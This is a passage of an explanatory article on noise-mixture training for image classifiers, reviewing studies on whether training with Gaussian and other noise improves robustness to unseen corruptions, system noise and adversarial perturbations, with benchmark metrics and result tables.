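# Training on system noise and natural corruptions: how much robustness it gives against unseen perturbations

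## What is training on a noise mixture, and what counts as an unseen perturbation?

Noise-mixture training is a way of making a machine-learning model less sensitive to disturbances in its input. The developer trains the model on ordinary examples and altered copies of them, such as photographs with added grain, blur, fog or compression artefacts, or photographs decoded by different software. The labels don't change, so a foggy picture of a dog is still labelled as a dog. Developers do this because models trained only on clean data cope badly with such changes. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) reported that image classifiers of the time had an error of 22% on ordinary test photographs and 64% on artificially corrupted ones.

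Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes, and ships it in a phone app. Some users have a cheap camera that takes grainy pictures in poor light. Some phones shrink each photograph to the size the model needs with the chip maker's own routine, which rounds pixel values differently from the routine used in training. One user wants a forbidden picture to pass as harmless, so he computes a faint pattern, tailored to this model, that makes it give the wrong answer. Training on grainy photographs may well help with the cheap camera, but it won't necessarily help with the different resizing routine or the attacker's pattern.

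### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss ℓ (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) small on the training data. Noise-mixture training adds a second term:

J(θ) = (1 − λ) · E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] + λ · E[ ℓ(θ; t(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its label, E is an average over the data, and t is a perturbation drawn at random from a distribution Q. The second average is also taken over the draws of t. The developer fixes Q in advance, and it does not depend on the model's current weaknesses. In the simplest case, Gaussian noise training, t adds an independent, normally distributed number to every pixel.

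The developer has to choose which types of perturbation go into Q, how severe they may be, and what share λ of the training they take up. Severity is usually an explicit setting. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a comparison of training methods for natural corruptions, writes it as a bound ρ on how much variation training allows. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) uses impulse noise, which turns random pixels fully on or off, and its severity is the probability that any given pixel is affected, up to 0.65. The developer also has to choose when to apply the noise, which the formula doesn't specify. In that paper, the models see noise on every image in one of every five full passes through the data, and clean images in the other four. Over the whole run λ is about 0.2, but at any one moment the model is fitting only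 one of the formula's two terms.

The labels limit how severe the augmentation can be. The objective keeps the label y fixed whatever the transformation t does to the image x, but a strong enough t removes the object from the image. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, point out that aggressive augmentation can break the assumption that the label still fits the image, so the model learns to give confident answers for images that no longer support them.

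What does the noisy term actually reward? For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a Taylor expansion around the clean image gives an answer:

E[ ℓ(x + δ) ] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) · (sum over pixels of the second derivative of ℓ)

The first-order term of the Taylor expansion drops out because the noise pushes each pixel up as often as down. The remaining term penalises curvature, so training favours a model whose loss does not bend sharply as pixels change. Impulse noise moves every pixel towards mid-grey on average, so a first-order term remains in the derivation by Wiemann and colleagues. This term is proportional to σ times the product of (½ − x) with the gradient of the loss. They interpret it as a penalty on the gradient's size, which seems a little generous because the product can be negative, and it becomes a penalty only once they replace it with an upper bound. The Taylor expansion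 is also only a rough approximation when noise has overwritten two pixels in three.

Adversarial training changes the second term in one respect, and the change matters a great deal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that move no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. An average over random draws has become a maximum over deliberate ones, and the maximum depends on θ, so the training program must look for it afresh as the model changes. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD): take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back into S if it has left it, repeat. This is expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of a tenfold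 increase in training time.

Their own method, AugMix, keeps the fixed distribution but makes it very varied. For each photograph, the program builds three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends the outcome with the original, and does all this twice. An extra term in the loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalises the model if its predictions for the original and the two blends disagree. J(θ) has no such term, so a gain from AugMix may not come from the noisy data alone.

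### Three classes of noise

A natural corruption is a change to the input that does not depend on the model, such as sensor noise, blur, snow on the lens, or heavy compression. Researchers nearly always simulate these corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make one particular model fail.

System noise is a difference that comes from the software or hardware running the model. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark for it, sorts the causes by stage. Before the model runs, a program must decode the JPEG file, resize the image and sometimes convert its colour format. Decoding involves an inverse cosine transform, and some libraries use a fast approximation that shifts pixel values slightly. Inside the model, the chip may store numbers in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training, or enlarge intermediate results by a different rule. After the model has run, object detectors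 round the coordinates of their boxes up or down. Only the pre-processing differences fit the formula above unchanged, since a change of number format alters the computation and not x.

Image-resizing routines with the same name can produce different results in different libraries. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) shrank a synthetic 6-by-6 pattern with the "nearest neighbour" method in Pillow and OpenCV. One library returned an all-black image and the other an all-white one. The outputs differ far less for ordinary photographs, but still enough to change accuracy by roughly one to five points.

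RobustART, a large robustness benchmark that Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, built on ImageNet, compares the three classes as follows.

| | Natural corruption | System noise | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the model | no | no | yes |
| Visible to a person | yes | no | no |
| Independent of the particular image | yes | yes | no |
| Frequency in use | high | high | low |
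| Computing cost | medium | low | high |

These ratings are rough judgements, and some have exceptions. *SysNoise* lists colour conversion and number format as dependent on the input. Even if attacks are rare overall, they matter to an operator whose users have a reason to attack. The category "natural noise" in Tang and colleagues is also broader than corruption as defined here, because it includes ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs. ImageNet-A excludes every picture that certain classifiers got right. Those classifiers were ResNet-50s, a standard convolutional network often used for experiments in this field, so the set does depend on a model, though not necessarily the one being tested. Such photographs are better classed as a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

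### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-S

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the standard test for natural corruptions. ImageNet-C takes ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
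- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The corruptions range from barely noticeable to severe enough to ruin the image. The images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so every "Gaussian noise" image also has slight JPEG corruption.

The benchmark's rule is that researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four more corruptions, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise.

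ImageNet-S is the counterpart for system noise. The original version, by Wang and colleagues, contains the same photographs decoded with three libraries (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and resized with six methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, each in Pillow and OpenCV). Wang and colleagues vary one step at a time, using Pillow's bilinear resizing when they test decoders and Pillow's decoder when they test resizers. They store the results as raw arrays, which avoids a second round of JPEG compression. Tang and colleagues describe a version with seven resizing modes and compute their spread over combinations of decoder and resizer, so the spreads in the two papers are not directly comparable.

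### How the measurements work

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Every other metric measures how that share changes under some disturbance.

For ImageNet-C the usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write E(c, s) for the model's error on corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) for the error of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. Then

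CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)]

and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others.

A made-up example with two corruptions shows how the mCE can differ from a plain error rate. On Gaussian noise, the model has errors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, which add up to 250, while AlexNet's add up to 400. The model's corruption error is therefore 250/400, or 62.5%. On brightness, the model's errors add up to 125 and AlexNet's to 250, which gives 50%. The mCE is the average of the two, 56.25%, but the model's plain error rate, averaged over the same ten tests, is only 37.5%. A reader who mistakes the mCE for an error rate will think the model is much worse than it is.

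A model's mCE may also fall only because it is a better classifier overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator to measure how much performance the model loses through corruption. Their ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error increases more from its clean level than AlexNet's does.

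Papers differ in what they report under these headings. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both the plain average error and the mCE, and notes that research groups have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines. Hendrycks and colleagues divide by AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C, but not on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny images. Siedel and colleagues report average accuracy over 19 corruptions instead of 15. Tang and colleagues' score is the hardest to reconcile with the others. They define it as 1 − mCE and report 41.4 for ResNet-50, which implies an mCE of 58.6, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich found 76.7. Different training recipes could explain part of the gap, but 18 points is a lot. The 41.4 would make more sense as a plain average accuracy, since the AugMix paper quotes 64% error (36% accuracy) for models of the period. Readers can safely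 compare ImageNet-C scores only within one paper, or between papers that both print the formula and appear to have followed it.

A further limitation is that the mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequency. Frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression, although most cameras will never be pointed through frosted glass and nearly all photographs undergo JPEG compression.

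For system noise, *SysNoise* measures the accuracy drop, which is accuracy in the training pipeline minus accuracy in the deployed one. When several alternatives are tested, it reports the mean and the largest drop, and the largest tends to grow with the number of alternatives. A drop can be negative. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizer scored 77.4% with that resizer and 78.0% with OpenCV's version.

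The other common measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across pipelines; Tang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher is better. It measures consistency and nothing else. Wang and colleagues found that, across six resizers, an ordinary model had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, while the most strongly adversarially trained model in one series had 0.36. By this measure the second model is about six times as stable. But its accuracy with the standard resizer was 54.3%, against 75.6% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's worst resizer still gave 70.6%, nearly 16 points above the other model's best. A spread can shrink because accuracy has fallen everywhere, and it should never appear without the accuracies behind it. (The mean accuracies that Wang and colleagues print for resizing are no help here, because they divide the sum of six values by seven.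 The figures just given are the individual ones.)

One way to measure robustness to an attack is accuracy on the perturbed images. Tang and colleagues prefer to measure how many of the images the model first classified correctly it still classifies correctly after the attack, as a share. Their stricter variant counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a set. Both of their scores leave out images that the model got wrong before the attack, so they too should be reported with clean accuracy. They also depend on the size of the allowed perturbation and on how hard the attacker searches.

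### Five degrees of "unseen"

Nearly every paper on robustness claims some gain on perturbations absent from training. These claims differ greatly in strength, so it helps to rank them. If the training mixture contains clean photographs and photographs with mild Gaussian noise, a test perturbation can be new in five ways.

1. A new severity: strong Gaussian noise. The developer has the right type in the mixture and the wrong strength.
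2. A new corruption of the same kind: shot noise, say, whose grain varies with the brightness of the scene. The statistics differ, but it is still random fluctuation from pixel to pixel.
3. A new kind of corruption: fog, motion blur, or another image resizer. Nothing in the mixture resembles it, though somebody can still write it down as a procedure and simulate it.
4. A real shift: photographs from an unfamiliar camera, or drawings and sculptures of the familiar objects. Many things change together and nobody has a formula for them.
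5. An adversary who adapts: somebody who examines the finished model and looks for the input on which it fails.

In the phone app, the resizer is at the third degree, the cheap camera at the fourth, and the attacker at the fifth. The camera belongs at the fourth even if Gaussian noise imitates part of its effect well.

The scale orders tests by their distance from the training mixture, not by difficulty. Gaussian noise at the highest severity is a first-degree test, yet it can be much harder than a slight change of brightness, a third-degree test that most models pass. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on blurred images failed another first-degree test, the same blur with other settings.

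At the fifth degree, unlike the other four, a perturbation is new because someone selected it using the model being tested. Such an adversarial perturbation may be no larger than the noise in the training mixture, and random sampling could in principle have produced it. A transfer attack, which uses perturbations computed for a different model, is a weaker test and does not reach this degree.

Some boundaries are a matter of judgement. ImageNet-C's "digital" category groups JPEG compression with elastic distortion, though the two have little in common, and its pixelation resembles the output of a crude resizer. Still, the scale exposes a weakness in the benchmark's rule. A developer who trains on uniform noise complies with the rule, since uniform noise is not among the 15 corruptions. But the three noise corruptions in the benchmark are then second-degree tests, and the mCE averages them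 with the others, such as fog and blur. A large gain on those three and none elsewhere would look like a respectable general improvement unless the results were reported for each corruption.

Hendrycks and colleagues were more careful than the rule requires. They removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image) from AugMix's list of operations because these overlapped with ImageNet-C, and they used no noise or blur. When they tested a rival method that pastes patches of Gaussian noise into images, they used uniform noise instead. This change moved that method from training on a test corruption to the second degree on the scale above, not the third.

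All of this assumes that the "clean" data are free of corruptions, which is approximately true of ImageNet. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is not true of datasets with hundreds of millions of images from the web.Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public web collection, for ImageNet-C's corruptions by name and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. A model trained on such a collection has therefore been trained on a noise mixture unintentionally, and the types, severities and proportion of corrupted images are unknown. If it scores well on ImageNet-C, we can't tell from the score alone whether it generalises to unseen corruptions or is familiar with these ones from training.

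Their remedy is a new test set with six deliberately bizarre distortions, such as photographs rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures or cut into bent vertical lines. Two measurements support the claim that these are further from the web data than ImageNet-C is. A standard distance between sets of image features is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also do much worse on LAION-C, but this result should be read cautiously, because part of the difficulty is by design: Li and colleagues tuned the highest intensity until either people or a current vision model did no better than chance. The search results and the feature distance do not have this problem, and they are enough to show that a perturbation is seen or unseen relative to everything a model has trained on, including whatever its developer never catalogued.

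## Does training on some natural corruptions help against others?

Two experiments, published two years apart by overlapping groups in Tübingen, gave nearly opposite answers. In the first, networks trained on one kind of noise had almost no robustness to another kind. In the second, networks trained on Gaussian noise did better on other kinds of noise, and also on blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Both are old for this field and relied mainly on ResNet-50, but much of the later argument about noise-mixture training stems from them.

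### Networks trained on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and networks recognise distorted images. They reduced ImageNet to 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. Human observers saw each image for a fifth of a second before picking a category, and made 82,880 choices over twelve experiments. People were more robust than three standard pretrained networks to every distortion except minor colour changes, and the gap was large for uniform noise and blur. Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether training networks on the distortions would close the gap.

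The researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. Nine networks each trained on a single type of picture: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which leaves only fine detail), phase noise (which shifts the image's component waves out of position), rotation, uniform noise, or salt-and-pepper noise. Eight more trained on uniform noise in half of their pictures and one other type in the rest. The last two each trained on every type except one of the two noises. The training program drew severities at random from the levels used in the tests, so a network trained on blur was tested on blur levels already used in its training.

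Uniform noise adds an independent random number, drawn evenly from −w to w, to each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and w goes up to 0.9. Salt-and-pepper noise turns up to 95% of pixels black or white at random. Geirhos and colleagues converted each picture to grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding either kind of noise, so the two sets differ only in the noise.

Each network far outperformed the human observers on the distortion it had trained on. On the other distortions the results were mixed, with a few small gains and some losses compared with the network trained only on ordinary colour pictures. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to a person.

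Training on more types of distortion barely helped against unseen ones. The two networks trained on all types but one reached high accuracy on the distortions in their training. On the missing noise they scored about 11 to 14%, only five to eight points above guessing, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The networks trained on uniform noise and one other distortion improved on a few unseen distortions, but they had also trained for twice as long. Geirhos and colleagues found that longer training on uniform noise alone also raised accuracy, so they did not attribute the improvement to the extra distortion.

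Training on salt-and-pepper noise and testing on uniform noise is only the second degree on the previous section's five-degree scale, a new corruption of the same kind. If networks fail at this, there is little reason to expect them to succeed on fog or motion blur.

A network can also misclassify many new pictures with noise that it has trained on. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise. An ordinary network classifies 95% of clean test pictures correctly. Accuracy on an unfamiliar noise should therefore be compared with that of a network trained on that noise, as Geirhos and colleagues did, rather than with clean accuracy, which is too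 high a standard.

### Gaussian noise and adversarial noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet, continuing its training at a low learning rate for 30 to 90 passes through the data. In every batch, half of the pictures stayed clean and half received Gaussian noise, so λ in the training objective was 0.5. They also tuned the noise's standard deviation σ and found that about 0.5 worked best. Noise this heavy moves a typical pixel by a good part of the distance from black to white, and the program clips any value that leaves the valid range.

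Their second method, adversarial noise training, replaces the Gaussian distribution with one that a small neural network learns. This generator takes Gaussian random numbers and reshapes them into the noise that most confuses the classifier, while the classifier learns to withstand it:

minimise over θ: max over φ of E[ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from p(φ)

Here φ is the generator's parameters and p(φ) is the distribution of noise it produces. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a separate worst change δ for each picture. The generator doesn't take the picture as input, so it can only learn a distribution, and in the basic version its architecture also makes the noise at each pixel independent. It can learn, for instance, to make a few large changes if they do more damage than many small ones, but it cannot draw a pattern over a dog's face. The researchers fix the overall size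 of the noise to match Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.

To keep the classifier from forgetting older noise as it learns to resist the newest, each training batch is 50% clean images, 30% images with noise from the current generator, and 20% images with noise from earlier ones. Training also restarts the generator from scratch about three times per pass through the data, in case it is stuck with a poor strategy. In one variant, the generator can correlate noise within a 3-by-3 pixel neighbourhood, which produces small blotches a little like snowflakes.

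Rusak and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet-C with and without its three noise corruptions. The last four columns of the table below are averages of their per-corruption figures, most of which they round to whole points.

| Training (accuracy in %) | Clean | All 15 | Without noise | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
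| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Gaussian, five values of σ | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65.3 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 65.0 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 64.3 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 |

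Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raises average accuracy by 10.2 points over all 15 corruptions and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The three noise corruptions account for about three-fifths of the total gain. Outside the noise category, average accuracy still rises by 4.8 points, which results available in 2018 gave no reason to expect.

Speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels, gives an actual example of the weakness in the benchmark's rule described in the previous section. The rule allows training on speckle, which is one of the tuning corruptions. Doing so raises the model's average by 7.2 points, but the gain is 27 points on noise and 2.2 points on everything else.

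The gains outside the noise category are also uneven. With σ = 0.5, accuracy rises by about 11 points on frosted glass, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur. It barely changes on brightness and contrast, and on fog it falls from 45.8 to 44%. Accuracy on fog also falls slightly with five values of σ (to 45%) and with both versions of adversarial noise (to 44%). The gains are largest on corruptions that damage fine detail, while fog and contrast change an image on a larger scale (see the next section). This pattern does not hold on a corrupted version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the same group's Gaussian training raised accuracy on fog from 50 to 91%.

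The five-value mixture, which uses exactly the noise strengths of ImageNet-C's Gaussian corruption, scores seven points higher on noise than the single σ of 0.5 and about two points lower on the other corruptions. The overall averages are almost identical. A developer who compared only the averages or the noise scores would miss that the single σ is better for blur, pixelation and compression. All five values are below 0.5, so this comparison changes the strength of the noise as well as its variety.

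Rusak and colleagues chose σ by comparing accuracies on ImageNet-C itself, so blur and weather had some influence on which model they selected, even though neither was used in training. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because they tuned one setting over a short list of values, but the four tuning corruptions exist to prevent it.

Adversarial noise training is more complex than training on well-tuned Gaussian noise, but outside the noise category it is only 0.6 points more accurate. The researchers report no spread over repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance. A classifier trained only on random draws from noise distributions that generators had already learned reached 47.3% outside the noise category, against 47.7% for the full method. Leaving noise from earlier generators out of the full method reduced accuracy to 46.5%, below plain Gaussian noise. The 3-by-3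 version raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, as its designers had hoped, but lowered it somewhat on blur. The benefit also depends on the architecture. Adversarial noise training improved accuracy outside the noise category by 5.4 points in the ResNet-50 but by 2.8 points in a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

AugMix trains on neither noise nor blur, yet it does best outside the noise category among the methods in the table. It is weaker on noise, which suggests combining it with noise training. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) tests this combination with Gaussian noise. Adding AugMix cut the average error from 92.2 to 89.1% on noise and from 87.2 to 80.7% on the other twelve corruptions. The high errors mean these classifiers were much weaker than those in the table, so the size of the improvement may not carry over. Rusak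 and colleagues had earlier combined their 3-by-3 noise with stylised training pictures, in which a painting's texture replaces the original one. Accuracy outside the noise category was 50.6%, about the same as with AugMix alone, and accuracy on noise stayed high, but clean accuracy fell by two points.

### Why the results differ

The results differ most on noise itself. In 2018, training on one type of noise had not helped against another. Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, which is much the same as salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. They also measured how much random noise it takes to change a network's answer. Training on Gaussian noise raised the median from 39.0 to 74.8 units for Gaussian noise and from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise, so the network resisted both about equally well.

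Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the severity of the noise. They argue that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise, and that a network trained on noise that is too strong overfits to that kind. If the noise is too weak, the pictures differ too little from clean ones for the network to learn anything from them. Rusak and colleagues recommend a level in between.

A rough calculation supports this only in part. Uniform noise between −w and w has a standard deviation of w/√3, so the strongest setting in 2018, w = 0.9, comes to 0.52, almost exactly what Rusak and colleagues recommend. The noise was severe because the picture kept only 30% of its contrast. Relative to the picture, the noise was 0.52/0.3, or about 1.7, roughly three and a half times the recommended level.

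But this was the top of the range. The program chose among eight levels with equal probability, including one with no noise. Five of the eight fall below 0.5 on this relative scale, and the average of all eight is about 0.54 (ignoring the clipping of extreme values). So the network trained on uniform noise was given plenty of moderate noise, and it still failed on salt-and-pepper noise at a level that Geirhos and colleagues describe as intermediate. Severity is a better explanation for the opposite direction, where a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise is tested on uniform noise, because salt-and-pepper training replaced 44% of the pixels on average. Severity probably explains part of the results, but it can't easily explain all of them.

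The 2018 networks also differed in learning from scratch, from a fifth as many pictures, and in having only 16 categories to tell apart. Most never saw a clean colour picture. The two that trained on all types but one did see some, and they failed too, so a lack of clean pictures can't be the whole explanation either. Neither group tried to separate these causes by repeating the 2018 experiment with a pretrained network and milder noise, changing one thing at a time.

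A comparison with Ford and colleagues comes closer to a controlled test. They had also trained on Gaussian noise and found only a modest improvement on ImageNet-C. Their network was an InceptionV3, a different convolutional architecture. They trained it from scratch, put noise on every picture, and drew σ evenly between 0 and 0.4. In the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, which accompanies their paper, Rusak and colleagues apply their own recipe to the same architecture, with σ fixed at 0.4 for half of the pictures. The average σ over all pictures is 0.2 in both cases, so the total amount of noise is similar and its distribution differs. Sorting their per-corruption results into two groups gives these averages:

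| InceptionV3 (accuracy in %) | Noise, before → after | Other corruptions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 35.2 → 38.9 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Rusak and colleagues | 40.3 → 59.9 | 42.0 → 46.9 |

Outside the noise category, the supposedly weak recipe gained 4.0 points and the strong one 4.9, so transfer to blur, weather and digital corruptions was much the same in both. Nearly all of the difference between them is in the noise category, where the weak recipe gained 3.7 points and the strong one 19.7. Because most of the newer recipe's advantage is on the type of perturbation it trained on, its higher overall average doesn't show that it generalises far better.

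The newer recipe still does better on clean accuracy, which rose from 77.2 to 78.1%, whereas it fell from 75.9 to 74.2% in the experiment by Ford and colleagues. Fine-tuning probably explains some of this difference. Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on noise from scratch, for 120 passes through the training data, and got worse results than with fine-tuning, though they do not say by how much. They report no experiment that isolates the effect of keeping half of each batch clean.

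### Mixing several kinds of noise

If one strong noise leads to overfitting, a mixture of noises might avoid it. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, tested this idea with noise defined by its size. A p-norm is a way of measuring how far an altered picture is from the original:

‖δ‖ₚ = ( |δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

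With p = 2, the Lp norm of a change to an image is its ordinary distance from the original. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest change to any single pixel value, and by convention p = 0 refers to the share of values that change. Attack researchers use these norms to limit how much an attacker may change an image. Siedel and colleagues instead draw a random change from all those of size up to ε. The result resembles Gaussian noise for p = 2 and salt-and-pepper noise for p = 0, and it is uniform noise for p = ∞.

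They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and measured its error on random p-norm noise and, separately, on 15 corruptions that involve no pixel noise. A selection of the results:

| Training noise (error in %) | Clean | p-norm noise | 15 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| p = 2, ε up to 1 | 24.8 | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| p = 2, ε up to 2.5 | 29.0 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| p = ∞, ε up to 0.02 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
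| p = ∞, ε up to 0.04 | 28.9 | 37.4 | 47.0 |
| p = 0, 2 and ∞ mixed | 26.0 | 28.4 | 41.8 |

For a single type of noise, the pattern fits the severity explanation. Training with stronger noise greatly improves robustness to noise, but it removes the small improvement on other corruptions and leaves the network slightly worse on them than an ordinary network. Siedel and colleagues state that this holds for every norm except p = 0, but their results also show an exception at p = 0.5, where doubling ε lowered the error on the other corruptions from 45.8 to 44.2%.

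The mixture does much better, with an error on the other corruptions 4.4 points below that of the ordinary network. It does so even though it contains some of the strongest noise in the experiment, with ε up to 5 for p = 2, twice the maximum in the single-noise runs. Strong noise seems to do less harm when combined with milder and differently shaped noise. The mixture differs from the single-noise runs in both variety and range of strengths, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. In a 2018 experiment, training on eight types of picture did not prepare a network for a ninth. But that test used pictures with very little contrast, and success meant coping with a noise on which an ordinary network failed badly, which is much harder than lowering the average error by a few points.

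Another way to vary the noise is to draw a new strength for every picture. The method in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* does this and, like AugMix, also penalises inconsistent predictions. Unlike most others, the paper leaves Gaussian noise out of its scores. The remaining noise types are all second-degree tests, and on them it reports improvements of 4.2 to 18.4% over adversarial training and varied augmentation methods, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. For all common corruptions together, it reports an improvement of 3.7% when the method is added to other augmentations, so that result does not come from noise alone. The paper also notes that an earlier method with a fixed noise level performs badly on fog and contrast, the same two corruptions on which the ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues gained nothing.

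Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied this question beyond classification, in networks that steer a car from camera images. They trained the networks on basic perturbations and tested them on seven ImageNet-C corruptions left out of training. This shows robustness to unseen corruptions, which an average over all 15 corruptions would obscure. Their method, gradient-free adversarial training, chooses perturbations partly by how much they hurt the model's performance, so a gain from it could not be credited to a fixed noise mixture alone. *AutoJoin* (2022) continued this work on steering and added a network component that learns to remove the perturbation from the image.

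### Newer architectures

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still repeats the negative result from 2018, that training on specific corruptions fails against unseen ones, and cites earlier work for it. It also notes that fine-tuning models pretrained on large datasets can make them considerably more robust to distribution shift. If so, pretraining matters as much as the noise used in training, and results from small networks trained from scratch may be a poor guide to current models.

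The closest thing to a modern replication is *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026). Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how they relate to each other, have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the perturbations are Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise at three levels each. The researchers applied each of the six corruptions to 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each resulting set. The models improved on new pictures with the corruption they had trained on, but training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy on noise, and vice versa.

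This agrees with Geirhos and colleagues that training on one type of corruption gives no protection against another, though the transformers at least did not get worse. It conflicts with Rusak and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 gained eight points on defocus blur after training on noise. Architecture and the training recipe are both possible reasons for the difference. The transformers trained on a single corruption at a single level, with no clean pictures mixed in and less than a hundredth of the data. The result shows that this limited training on noise does not transfer to blur. No one has yet tested whether a vision transformer would improve on blur with the full 2020 recipe, which keeps half of each batch clean, tunes σ and uses the whole of ImageNet.

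## What decides whether the robustness carries over?

Training on Gaussian noise made Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 more robust to frosted glass, pixelation and JPEG compression, but not to fog. There are two main accounts of such patterns. According to the similarity account, robustness carries over to corruptions that affect a network in much the same way as something in the training mixture. According to the frequency account, noise training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which helps when a corruption damages fine detail and can hurt when the corruption acts on a larger scale. Both accounts explain a good deal but have clear failures.

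### Similarity in feature space

When AugMix blends copies of a photograph shifted sideways by different amounts, the result looks much like motion blur, even though motion blur isn't in the training mixture. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether such resemblances matter. They trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers, each on blends made with one type of simple operation, and tested them all on motion blur. The classifiers trained with geometric operations did much better than one trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour operations did no better. Excluding the 15 test corruptions from training therefore doesn't exclude everything that resembles them.

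To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption. They compute it in five steps:

1. Take a network trained with only the default augmentation and use its last hidden layer, which turns a picture x into a list of numbers g(x), its features.
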